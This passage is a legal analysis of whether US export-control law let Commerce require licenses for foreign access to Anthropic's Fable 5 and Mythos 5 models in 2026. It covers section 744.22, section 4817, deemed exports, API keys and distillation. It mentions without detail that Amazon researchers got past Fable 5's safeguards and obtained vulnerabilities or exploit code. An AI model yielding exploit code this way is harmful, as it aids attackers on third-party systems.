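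Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave BIS's finding of risk a factual basis. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a fast and sweeping suspension as the conservative choice when officials think a jailbreak could open cyber capabilities to foreigners, because they can stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. The June 26 letter fits this account fairly well. Commerce reassessed the "diversion risks" and exempted recipients it had vetted, which also explains why Mythos 5, which had few customers, came back before Fable 5.

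But this argument would also let BIS use section 744.22 to require a license for any popular product in any country, since anything sold widely might reach a Russian intelligence officer through someone else. The section's list of countries would then have no practical effect. The section also uses the phrase "specific exports." A requirement for two named models is specific about the product, but it covers every export of them to anyone, whereas the chip letters narrowed the class of transactions by destination or buyer. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person regardless of country or end use.

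The difficulty of screening users also does little to explain where the letter drew its line. To obey it without shutting down, Anthropic would have had to establish every user's citizenship or immigration status. If it could do that, it could just as easily have turned away only nationals of the countries BIS lists. That narrower restriction would still miss a Canadian working secretly for the GRU, but the June 12 letter would also have missed an American doing so, since US citizens at home needed no license. Commerce might answer that a foreign agent is more likely to be a foreigner, which is probably true, but that hardly justifies treating a Canadian nurse in Seattle as a risk of diversion to Russia.

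The government's case is weakest for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company knew who they were, so an inability to screen users was no reason to restrict them. Foreign researchers, unlike customers, could have access to the model weights and could steal or leak them. But Commerce would need some reason to think a British engineer on a San Francisco payroll would do that, and after two weeks it dropped the restriction for all of Anthropic's foreign staff, at least for Mythos 5.

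How much an adversary stood to gain is also disputed. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities attributed to Fable 5 in Amazon's report. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar point in an open letter to Lutnick, according to Bracy. If Chinese intelligence could already get the same help from a Chinese model, denying it Fable 5 would achieve little. The government would reply that Amazon's technique was a warning about what else might get past the safeguards, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. That reply has some force, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But it supports concern about Mythos-level capabilities more than a finding based on the particular flaws in the report.

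Four House members from both parties pressed Lutnick on these points on June 18. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other developers.

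The text of section 744.22(b) could support a license requirement for the listed countries, and for customers elsewhere when BIS has some reason to suspect diversion. A short worldwide freeze while officials identified those customers is harder to defend but not absurd. The June 12 letter was an open-ended rule for every foreign person, including the company's own employees, which went well beyond what the section was written to do. Commerce's best answer may be that the worldwide reach could rest instead on section 4817, which has no list of countries. All of this assumes that the models are items subject to the EAR and that giving someone access exports them, and section 744.22 establishes neither.

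### What Kessler told Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review companies' license applications. For is-informed letters, Kessler said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process."

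Kessler's answer seems correct for section 744.22(b), which gives the power to BIS and mentions no other agency. But in the letter, Lutnick also relied on section 4817, a U.S. Code provision that provides for an interagency process to identify a technology before Commerce controls it. Kessler's answer does not resolve the question for that section.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before Commerce acted. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a separate part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Anthropic had reported two weeks earlier that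 CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." That assessment seems at odds with a finding of unacceptable risk, though safeguards can be strong in general and still have one serious flaw.

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could make the next developer take part. Kessler replied that developers had now seen the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread when a company does not follow the voluntary process.

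That use of the tools is hard to reconcile with section 744.22(b), which depends on a risk of diversion to military intelligence. A company does not create such a risk by declining to show the government a model. Kessler could say that without early access BIS has less evidence that the safeguards work, and so more reason to assume they don't. That argument might justify a letter about a particular model with dangerous abilities, but it would not justify one sent to punish a company for staying out of a voluntary program.

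Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules for everyone. Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier model releases, but told a Republican member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

The government has since influenced at least one other release without a known letter. On June 26, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. OpenAI had good reason to agree, because a competitor had just lost its two newest models within hours. No second is-informed letter about an AI model appears to have become public by early December 2026, but BIS sends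 these letters privately, and the public learned of the first one from Anthropic and the press.

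## Is a model, or what it writes, an item that BIS can control?

An ordinary export license requirement must apply to an item. In June 2026, Lutnick named two items, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but did not specify whether he meant their weights, the whole systems that Anthropic runs, or the text and code those systems produce.

### The weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put model weights on the control list once, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued the rule a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the "parameters" of AI models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations. The rule defined parameters as any values learned during training, meaning the weights.

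BIS explained how to count the operations. In a simple network with N parameters, each piece of training data takes about 2N operations to produce a prediction and another 4N to adjust the parameters. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6ND operations. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and so fall under the entry. With half as much data, it would need about 6 × 10^25 and fall outside it. The total included later fine-tuning and, in some cases, the computing used to generate synthetic training data. BIS admitted that the count was only a proxy for what a model can do and said it would consider better measures.

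The entry had two main exclusions. It did not cover published weights, or new versions of them unless a developer had added a great deal of training (more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations at a minimum). It also did not cover closed models trained with less computing than a developer would need to match the best published model. The effective threshold would rise as open models improved, and fewer closed models would be controlled. BIS saw no point in controlling weights when an adversary could download an equally good model.

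A company needed a license to export the remaining weights to any country. BIS would presume denial except for 18 friendly countries, such as Canada, Germany and Japan. Companies headquartered in those countries or in the United States could use a license exception if they met security conditions, and they did not need licenses for their own foreign employees.

An American company that had trained a model above the threshold could have copied the weights from Virginia to its own secure data center in Brazil under the exception. To give them to a Brazilian company, it would have needed a license that BIS expected to refuse. The new entry would not have required a license for a customer in São Paulo to send questions to either copy, because the requirement applied to moving the weights, and asking the model a question does not move them.

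BIS intended this result. It wrote that controlling where weights are stored would let people around the world keep using the most advanced models through applications and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions." BIS made this choice as a matter of policy and did not concede that it lacked the power to do more. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces conditions for approved foreign data centers, under which API access would become prohibited only if BIS imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. BIS evidently thought such restrictions were possible one day. It also recognized that someone might extract weights through an interface, but it addressed that risk by requiring data centers to limit and monitor how much information each interface gave out, rather than by requiring a license for each user.

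The government could argue that BIS tolerated API access in 2025 because of safeguards. BIS had explained that developers build in protections against dangerous requests, and that someone with the weights can remove them more easily. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards through ordinary use, which weakened the case for treating API access as the safe alternative. That is a sound reason to reconsider the policy, but the weights stayed on the server.

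On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS also promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The notice took 18 months. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. The formal rescission came on November 19 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about chips in foreign data centers.

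When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the regulations creating ECCN 4E091 were still formally in place. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the entry as already gone, which is true in practice but not formally. Lutnick did not rely on the entry, and it would have given him much less than he wanted, because the 2025 rule exempted Anthropic's foreign engineers, let allied companies use the exception, and placed no new restriction on API customers. Enforcing the rule would also have been awkward because Commerce had promised to ignore it.

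The weights no longer have their own ECCN, but Lutnick did not need one, because section 744.22, the military-intelligence provision he cited, covers even unlisted items.

Whether model weights are technology or software is less clear. BIS put 4E091 in group E, for technology, yet in the same document it described AI models as "software programs." Technology seems the better fit, because weights are numbers that a program's instructions use, not instructions themselves. Technology has to be information for developing, producing or using something, which here would be the model's own software, since it produces nothing meaningful without trained weights. The classification matters inside the United States, where showing the weights to a foreign engineer can be a deemed export if they are technology. If they are instead part of a program in machine-readable form, BIS's exclusion for object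 code may apply.

### The model as a whole

Mayer Brown believes that Commerce had never, before the June letter, claimed that a whole AI model is controlled technology, as distinct from the weights or source code inside it. A working model includes its weights, the code that runs them, the developer's standing instructions and the filters that screen questions and answers.

On June 26, Commerce granted a partial exemption that let Anthropic's foreign engineers return to Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. This is hard to explain if the controlled item was the weights. The two products share an underlying model, which suggests that they have the same weights. If they do, an engineer with full access to Mythos 5 already had whatever the restriction on Fable 5 was supposed to protect. The distinction makes more sense if Commerce was regulating two services with different customers and safeguards, but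 ECRA's definition of an item does not include services.

Commerce could treat the whole package as software. BIS's 2025 description supports this, and section 744.22 covers software as well as technology. But that would conflict with BIS's 2014 opinion that using software on a US server does not export it. Commerce would also have trouble restricting access by foreigners inside the country, because the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code.

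Calling the package technology avoids the object code problem but creates another. BIS's list of forms that technology can take includes the word "models," but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, so BIS was presumably thinking of the models engineers use to represent a design. Technology in any form must also be information for developing, producing or using some item, and Lutnick did not name one. Intrusion tools are the obvious candidate, given the concern about cyberattacks, but people were writing those long before Fable 5. The government could correctly reply that a drawing of a controlled engine is technology even though other engineers have designed other engines. But the drawing contains the information itself, while a general-purpose model is closer to a machine that might produce such a drawing on request.

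### Section 4817 and emerging technologies

Lutnick's other legal authority, section 4817, may offer a way around these definitions. Congress enacted it in 2018 out of concern that important new technologies were leaving the country before anyone had written controls for them. *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, as the section is titled, directs the President to set up a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. Those agencies are to identify technologies that are essential to national security and do not already fall within certain categories of critical technology listed in a separate foreign investment statute.

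According to the text on FindLaw, Congress also required the agencies to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread abroad. The process must include a period for public notice and comment.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce must establish "appropriate controls" on its export, reexport or in-country transfer. It may do so by publishing regulations or through "interim controls," such as, in the text that LegalFix reproduces, telling a particular person to get a license before exporting. That example is the government's strongest support in the statute, because it shows Congress foresaw that Commerce might act by writing to one company. Section 4817 therefore does not always require a public rule.

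The difficulty is that the technology has to be identified before Commerce can send the letter. Commerce may control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)," which sets out the interagency process. On a natural reading, the interim period runs from that identification to the final regulation. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), written soon after the law passed, described it in much the same way, as requiring BIS to lead an "interagency, regular order process" to identify technologies and add controls.

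Nothing public shows that the agencies identified Fable 5, Mythos 5 or a class of models that includes them. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through interagency review. His statement doesn't rule out an earlier identification, for which Commerce has two candidates.

Commerce began the process of identifying emerging technologies with a notice in November 2018. Ambrose (2018) reported that it covered 14 categories of technology, including quantum information technology. Artificial intelligence was another. But Commerce was asking the public how to identify emerging technologies, not deciding which ones to control. If naming the whole field of AI were enough to identify an emerging technology, Commerce could use an interim letter to control any AI software, even a spam filter.

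The AI Diffusion Rule is a better candidate for an identification. BIS wrote it after consulting the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies for a year. BIS found that national security required controls on the most advanced closed weights, published its reasons and invited comments. A government lawyer could plausibly call that an identification, whatever BIS called it. But BIS identified weights above a threshold and chose not to control API access. The administration would also be relying on findings from a rule it had disowned for a year.

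There is a practical argument for reading the statute more loosely. If the agencies have to finish a comment period before Commerce can send an interim letter, the letter will be of little use against an urgent danger. Congress described the process as "ongoing," so perhaps the agencies can identify a technology quickly and take comments later. But even on this reading, several agencies have to identify the technology. A letter that Commerce sent without any interagency step would fit the statute's description of an interim control but would not meet the condition for using one.

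The considerations Congress listed might also have made a control harder for Commerce to justify. Anthropic said that a Chinese model could find the same flaws as Fable 5, which bears on both foreign development and the likely effect of a control. Cremean applied the three considerations to AI in 2025, before the Anthropic dispute, and concluded that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that new ones should be narrow. Commerce could reasonably disagree about a model with unusual offensive abilities, and the statute allows that, but the agencies have to make that judgment.

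In Section 4817, Congress seems to have used "technology" in its everyday sense, for fields such as quantum computing, which include machines and programs as well as technical information. This helps the government, because Commerce may not need to show that a whole model fits the EAR's narrower definition. Commerce still needs an export, reexport or in-country transfer, because the section lets it control only those.

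### The 0Y521 holding category

BIS also has a public way to control a new product quickly. Its control list has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items that BIS wants to control before it has a permanent entry for them. The Y stands for the letter of a product group, such as D for software or E for technology. An entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends or replaces it. In January 2020, BIS used 0D521 for a narrow class of software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images.

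Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 for advanced AI models once it has decided which technical features concern it. Every developer could then see the threshold, whereas only Anthropic received the June letter. To publish an entry, BIS would also have to classify the item as software or technology and describe it in terms that competitors could apply to their own products.

The item would be hard to describe in a new entry. A threshold based on training operations is easy to check but is a poor measure of hacking ability, and a test of hacking ability could cover ordinary security tools. BIS could write the 2020 entry because the software it covered did one specific job. A general-purpose model doesn't, so BIS might have to rely on test scores, which would change with every new release. As with 4E091, a new entry would specify which item needs a license, but it would not make using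 that item on a US server an export.

### What a model writes

A model's answers leave the server, which is why Rozenshtein suggested that Commerce might be able to control them. The export regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use an item, and a model can write such information. If it explains to someone abroad how to build a controlled cyber tool, the explanation has crossed the border just as an engineer's e-mail would. Nobody has to show that the user received any part of the model.

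The argument is even simpler for computer code. Source code is software, and software is an item whether a person or a model wrote it. When a customer in Toronto receives a program from a model hosted in Virginia, software has gone from the United States to Canada. Almost all such programs would be EAR99 and need no license. But a letter under section 744.22 can cover EAR99 items, so the government could in principle use one to restrict much of what customers receive from a coding model.

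Whether a model's technical explanations are controlled can depend on the words "necessary" and "required." BIS uses "necessary" in its general definition of technology and "required" to decide which technology an entry on the control list covers. The EAR therefore contains both words, although Mayer Brown contrasts "necessary" in ECRA with "required" in the EAR. "Required" technology is only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for a product's controlled performance or function. For instance, knowing how to machine metal precisely is necessary for building a jet engine, but a special method of cooling the turbine blades may be what lifts the engine above the controlled level. Far fewer of a model's answers would meet this test than the many that could be "necessary" in the loose sense.

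ECCN 4E001 shows how this could work for cyberattacks. Paragraph (c) covers technology for the development of "intrusion software," which roughly means programs designed to evade or defeat a device's defenses and then take or change its data or make it run an outsider's commands. Suppose a user in São Paulo gets past a model's safeguards and asks how to write a program that avoids detection on a certain industrial controller and takes it over. If the model replies with a correct, unpublished method, that answer would qualify as controlled technology. Unlike paragraphs (a) and (b), paragraph (c) does not mention the note that brings in the word "required," so the government may not have to meet the stricter test that word imposes.

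Suppose a security engineer at a bank in São Paulo gives the same model some of the bank's own code. The model points out a flaw that an attacker could exploit and suggests a repair. This answer would not fall under paragraph (c), because BIS excludes "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response." These exclusions allow people to share flaws with those responsible for fixing them. Any code in the repair would still be software, but it would ordinarily be classified as EAR99.

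The two answers might describe the same flaw, but they differ in how much the model adds about exploiting it, and in who is asking and why. This matters for the June dispute because the public accounts differ on what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. Anthropic described a few minor vulnerabilities, while Mayer Brown cites reports that the bypass also gave access to working exploit code. A list of flaws for a software maker to fix probably falls outside the entry, but instructions for building an exploit could fall within it.

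Even a model's answer that qualifies as a controlled item does not always need a license. BIS's cybersecurity exception covers paragraph (c) in all but the most heavily embargoed countries, though it limits who may receive the information. Commerce can remove most exceptions with a letter under section 744.22, but it would then need to defend the finding about military intelligence.

### Answers that do not exist yet

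The Harvard Law Review essay raises two objections to defending the letter with this theory. First, Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention their outputs or any controlled item that the outputs might help someone build. Second, when Anthropic had to cut off its customers, the models had not yet written the dangerous answers. The essay argues that Commerce was at most restricting potential access to technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access was not a release.

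The timing objection is too broad if it means that Commerce can never require a license for information that nobody has yet put into words. A company that plans to teach foreign engineers how to make a controlled engine needs a license before the lecturer says anything. Licensing would be useless if the government could require a license only after the information was disclosed.

But the engine company knows what the lecture is about. An AI provider cannot tell in advance which customers' questions will lead to controlled technology, and most customers will never ask one that does. Under the June letter, Anthropic needed a license for someone who wanted a poem as well as for someone who wanted an exploit. Rozenshtein points out that to justify this, Commerce would have to argue that the safeguards were too weak to separate the two, so only a complete ban could stop the dangerous answers.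 Anthropic disputed that factual claim.

If the claim were right, it would support a temporary restriction while Anthropic repaired the filters, or a license requirement for particular kinds of answers. Mayer Brown offers a similarly narrow reading of the letter, in which Commerce was concerned about what the models could produce and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. The outcome of the dispute fits that reading fairly well, since Commerce lifted the requirement after Anthropic had trained a filter against the reported technique. But the reading does not fit Lutnick's June 12 letter, which restricted the models themselves, and a company facing criminal penalties has to obey the restriction as written.

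### Does offering a model to the public publish it?

Section 734.7 (eCFR, *Published*) ordinarily keeps open-weight models outside the EAR. It excludes unclassified technology and software that the public can obtain and freely pass on. BIS's examples include public websites, library collections, open conferences and subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the information. The exclusion does not cover some encryption software or files that let a machine produce certain firearms.

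The Harvard Law Review essay calls this "a plausible out" for Anthropic and describes the exclusion as covering software that has been widely disseminated. But Anthropic made Fable 5's answers available to the public and kept the weights and code to itself, so the model's wide use does not satisfy the exclusion. A subscriber to a technical journal receives the articles and can pass them on, whereas a Fable 5 subscriber could not pass on the model. Mythos 5 is an easier case, because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners.

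Anthropic could have charged any price for copies of Fable 5's weights and still published them, provided that anyone could buy them and share them freely. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), BIS told a company selling software and databases by mail order that it would avoid a license requirement if it charged no more than the cost of production and distribution. The current text has no such limit and expressly allows published information to be sold.

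The eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* also provides a license exception for mass-market software, but it would not have helped Anthropic either. Software under a license exception remains subject to the EAR, so Commerce could still have required a license under section 744.22.

Individual answers can qualify for the exclusion for published information more easily. If a model repeats an exploit that a researcher has already posted on an open website, the exploit is published and remains outside the EAR. A new method does not qualify, even if the model worked it out entirely from public sources, because nobody has published it. A provider would struggle to tell the two apart while the model is writing.

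The exclusion also creates a problem for the government's broader theory that ordinary use of Fable 5 is an export of the model. Under that theory, Commerce has to maintain that users receive the model's technology in some meaningful sense. But Anthropic had offered the same use to the general public since June 9. If using Fable 5 reveals its technology, Anthropic can argue that it had already published the technology and so taken it outside the EAR. The government's best reply is that information can reach many people and still be unpublished if they are not free to pass it on, so it would need to point to restrictions in Anthropic's terms of use. Anthropic can also make the simpler argument that its users never received the model's technology.

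## Does giving access to a model count as exporting or releasing it?

Even if the government proved that Fable 5 is an item BIS can control, it would still have to show that Anthropic exported the model by letting people use it. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Lutnick's June 12 letter restricted both "sending or taking" the model out of the country and "release of the model" to a foreign national. BIS defines those acts separately, and the definitions do not cover the same people.

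### Users abroad and foreign persons in the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States," which includes sending or taking an item out "in any manner." To treat access by a Canadian already in Seattle as an export, the government must rely on the deemed export rule. That rule applies when a foreign person who is already in the country receives technology or source code, whether through a release or by someone "otherwise transferring" it. Object code does not count.

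Whether giving a user in Toronto access to a model counts as an export depends on what crosses the border. When software crosses the border, object code counts as much as source code, and nobody has to read or understand it. A program on a sealed hard drive is exported when the drive leaves the United States, even if the buyer never plugs it in.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deliberately kept the two tests separate. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), it rejected a commenter's suggestion to add "release" after "actual shipment" because release "is a separate concept."

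The word "actual" is a problem for the government in the Toronto case because the model stays in Virginia and only its answer leaves. The phrase "in any manner" covers any method of sending an item out of the country, but the item itself must still leave. In the June 26 letter, which Axios quotes, Commerce described access to the hosted model as an export of "the Claude Mythos 5 Model," but it gave no reason for reading the regulation that way.

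The Bureau of Industry and Security can define "export" to include acts that don't move anything. Its *Part 734* treats transferring ownership or control of certain spacecraft to a foreign party as an export, even if the spacecraft stays where it is. It also treats making some encryption software "available for transfer outside the United States" over the internet as an export, unless the provider takes adequate precautions, such as checking the address of each system that requests a copy.

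That encryption rule is the closest BIS has come to regulating availability, and it still concerns copies that people abroad can download. An earlier version was already in force in 2014, when BIS concluded that foreign governments could use encryption software on a US server without an export. The government could fairly answer that BIS wrote an availability rule for encryption and could write one for AI models too, although it hasn't done so.

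### What a release has to reveal

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release requires either a "visual or other inspection" that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person.

To count as a release, an inspection must reveal technology or source code, and an exchange must be an exchange of technology or source code. A conversation with a model about late parcels meets neither condition, although it is plainly a written exchange. BIS gave hearing and touch as examples of "other inspection" in 2016, so the term could plausibly cover putting ten thousand carefully chosen questions to a model, but those questions would still have to reveal technology or source code.

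BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily enough to release the technology for making it. It added that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because such access "by definition, does not reveal technology or software." Three commenters wanted the regulation to say that an inspection must "actually" or "substantively" reveal something, but BIS did not change the text because it thought the meaning was already clear. The law firm Wiley read it the same way that year in *Get Ready Here They Come*. Three months later, the State Department took the same position on weapons data. Steptoe's *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-export, Retransfer* called this a notable change, because the department had long treated theoretical access as an export.

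The Harvard Law Review essay relies heavily on the "potential access" passage, which doesn't fit an AI customer perfectly. The passage best describes a foreign engineer whose account would open a folder of controlled drawings but who has never opened it. A Fable 5 customer has no permission to see the weights but does actually use the model, so the government can argue that this access is actual, not potential. That is true of access to the service, but the definition depends on what the foreign person learns. Someone who uses Fable 5 all day learns a good deal about what it can do but almost nothing about its weights.

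The government would have a stronger argument under a definition of release that BIS has since dropped. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a release included applying "personal knowledge or technical experience" acquired in the United States to situations abroad. That text was about people, but a hosted model does something similar when it applies what it learned in training to a user's problem without teaching the user how to solve it. BIS proposed in 2015 to limit the provision to cases in which the person's work reveals technology or software, then removed it in the final rule because the provisions on inspections and exchanges already covered those cases. Skilled work for a foreigner is therefore a release only if the foreigner learns the technology from it.

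BIS also wrote in 2016 that the EAR do not control services "as such," apart from two provisions on US persons and on items involved in violations. That gives Anthropic only limited support, because BIS added that it regulates exports of items whether or not they happen "in connection with a service." Calling an API a service therefore doesn't protect a provider that sends controlled source code through it.

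The government has one more argument about foreign persons in the United States, based on the phrase "or otherwise transferring." A commenter found the phrase confusing, but BIS kept it to show that releases are only one kind of transfer. A deemed export might therefore occur before anyone has learned anything, for instance when a company in Seattle gives a Canadian an unopened envelope of controlled drawings. Access to Fable 5 differs because the Canadian has the drawings, while a Fable 5 customer has only an account. If Anthropic closes the account, the customer keeps old answers but no part of the model.

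Mayer Brown reads the June 12 letter as treating API access as a release. That reading alone could not cover an American tourist using the model in Paris, because BIS defines a release by what a *foreign person* inspects or exchanges. To restrict the tourist's access, Commerce also has to argue that Anthropic transmitted the model itself to France.

### Passwords, encryption and software keys

*§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, excludes activities such as launching an item into space and sending properly encrypted files abroad, but it doesn't list using software on someone else's server. The government could make only a weak argument that this omission was deliberate, even though BIS wrote much of the list in 2016, partly with cloud computing in mind. An activity needs an exclusion only if it would otherwise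 be an export. Sending a file to Germany is normally an export, so BIS had to say when encryption changes that.

Encryption also doesn't let a provider send controlled answers freely. Providers routinely encrypt traffic with their customers, and BIS says that being able to access technology in encrypted form is not a release. But a customer decrypts the answer to read it, and BIS reasoned in 2016 that if encrypted files can cross borders freely, it has to control the means of decrypting them much as it would control the files.

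Section 734.19 of the Export Administration Regulations covers "access information." *Export Controls Evolving for Infosec Threats to Cloud, SaaS, IaaS, AI Platforms* (Todd, Chandler and MacCallum, 2024) describes this as information that gives access to encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form, such as a password, a decryption key or a network access code. Anyone who passes on access information knowing that this "would result in" an unauthorized release needs the same kind of authorization as for the technology or software itself.

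An API key resembles a network access code, but a customer can't use it to open the weights. The government would have had a better argument under BIS's original proposal, which used the words "cause or permit." Five commenters objected that an export happens only when something is actually exported or transferred, and BIS changed the wording to "result in."

BIS amended the section again in *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2023) to clarify that a release of software through access information can involve object code as well as source code. The amendment matters when a password lets someone abroad download a compiled program, but it doesn't make chatting with a model equivalent to downloading it.

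A later rule on software keys may be more useful to the government (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Chris McGuire, who had not seen the letter, told Schneider that it was unclear how the deemed export rules could reach API access but that there were "probably ways you could do it." The key rule might be one of them. Since December 2024, section 734.19(b) has covered keys that "allow users the ability to use" software or hardware. A key needs a license whenever the corresponding software would, even if the customer already has a copy.

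Read literally, this could include API keys. An API key lets a customer use software, and a new key sent to Toronto leaves the United States. If exporting Fable 5 to Toronto required a license, sending the key would require one too, even if the weights did not move.

The surrounding text suggests a narrower rule. BIS wrote about the "initial export" of software with its key and about renewing a customer's license to use it. Companies sell programs that customers install in this way. If BIS had meant to cover logins to remote software, it would have overturned its 2014 cloud opinion without mentioning it, in a passage headed "Clarification." BIS also asked the public whether it should address "other types of keys and software access control mechanisms," which suggests that it had not yet done so.

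Even a literal reading would not support all of the June order. The customers had received their existing keys before June 12, and using a key again does not export it again. People who use the chat page generally have a password and no API key. The paragraph also mentions only software and hardware, so the government would have to classify the model as software, not technology. For a Canadian in Seattle, that classification would make the exclusion for object code relevant.

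### The argument from distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. A developer sends the original model a very large number of prompts, saves the replies, and adjusts a second model until it tends to give similar ones. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will argue that giving users access to a model is equivalent to releasing it, because they could distill it.

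1. A model's weights, or the abilities they produce, are controlled technology.
2. A user who questions the model is inspecting it or having a written exchange with it.
3. With enough answers, a rival can train a model that does much of what the original does.
4. The rival has therefore received the original's technology.
5. The provider cannot tell which users are doing this, so giving any foreign person access releases the model.

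The first premise, that Fable 5 is a controlled item, is assumed, and the second is arguable. Anthropic would find it awkward to deny the third by claiming that its models' answers reveal nothing. As the Harvard Law Review essay notes, the company has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted capabilities from its models by systematically querying them.

The argument starts to fail at its fourth premise. A distilled model has its own weights and may differ from the original in size and design. Its developer has reproduced some of what the original does without learning how the original does it.

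In 2016, BIS changed its proposed definition of technology to refer to information "revealed," rather than "gleaned," through visual inspection. It agreed with a commenter that "gleaned" made the result depend on the viewer's capability, which is "unknowable and unquantifiable." That reasoning also bears on distillation, which depends heavily on the recipient's capability because it takes chips, engineers and a large collection of answers. A shop in Toronto could use a reply to sort a complaint, and a rival laboratory could use the same reply to train a model.

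The government could reasonably reply that information can add up. Ten thousand photographs of an engine from every angle may reveal its design, even if any one of them reveals nothing useful. BIS said only that a brief look is "not necessarily" enough, and a distillation campaign involves much more than a brief look. If a laboratory reconstructed something specific about the original model this way, calling the result a release would not be absurd.

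That reply could support part of the fourth premise, but not the fifth. It would show that a particular distillation campaign released technology, not that every foreign customer received it. Until someone distills the model, such a release is only a possibility, and BIS excluded "theoretical or potential access" from its definition of release.

It is also unclear that the provider would be responsible. Under section 734.15(b), anyone who causes a release, "to yourself or another person," needs authorization. BIS explained that a hacker who uses a password to take technology from a database causes the release, rather than the person who put the technology there. A laboratory that distills a model in breach of the provider's terms is in a somewhat similar position, though the comparison isn't exact, because an AI provider writes and sends every answer while the owner of a hacked database does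 nothing. BIS also said that the owner would be liable if it conspired with the hacker or knew what was coming. So if BIS warned a provider that certain accounts belonged to a distillation campaign, the provider would have a good reason to cut them off, since it would be in a much worse position if it kept answering them.

The government might have a stronger argument if it left out the original model's technology and treated the model's answers as technology for developing the copy. But then it would be controlling outputs and would have to explain why a label such as "late delivery" is *necessary* for developing anything.

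### The comparison with object code

The Harvard Law Review essay responds to the distillation argument by comparing hosted models to object code. Engineers can sometimes work backward from a compiled program to something like its source code, though the process is difficult and inefficient. BIS nevertheless excludes object code from deemed exports, so giving it to a foreign person in the United States does not count as releasing the source code. The essay argues that if the chance of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release of the source code, the chance of distillation should not make giving access to a hosted model a release of the model.

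A company in Seattle can give a Canadian engineer a complete working copy of a controlled program in object code without making a deemed export. The engineer can run the program offline, keep it and take it apart, while a hosted model's customer can only send questions to a program on somebody else's server. It would be odd if BIS required a license for the customer's access but not for the engineer's copy.

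Commerce can reasonably reply that BIS expressly excluded object code but has not done the same for hosted models. If model weights are technology, the object code exclusion does not apply to them directly, because BIS has no equivalent exclusion for technology in a form that people cannot read. Distillation may also be more practical than reconstructing source code, depending on the model and how much of its output the customer can collect.

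These replies weaken the comparison but don't defeat it. The deemed export rule also leaves out commodities, so selling a controlled chip to a Canadian in Seattle is not by itself a deemed export of the chip's design, even though the buyer could study it under a microscope. BIS evidently accepts some risk that foreigners in the United States will learn things from the products they use. It can decide not to accept that risk for AI models, but that would be a change to its rule.

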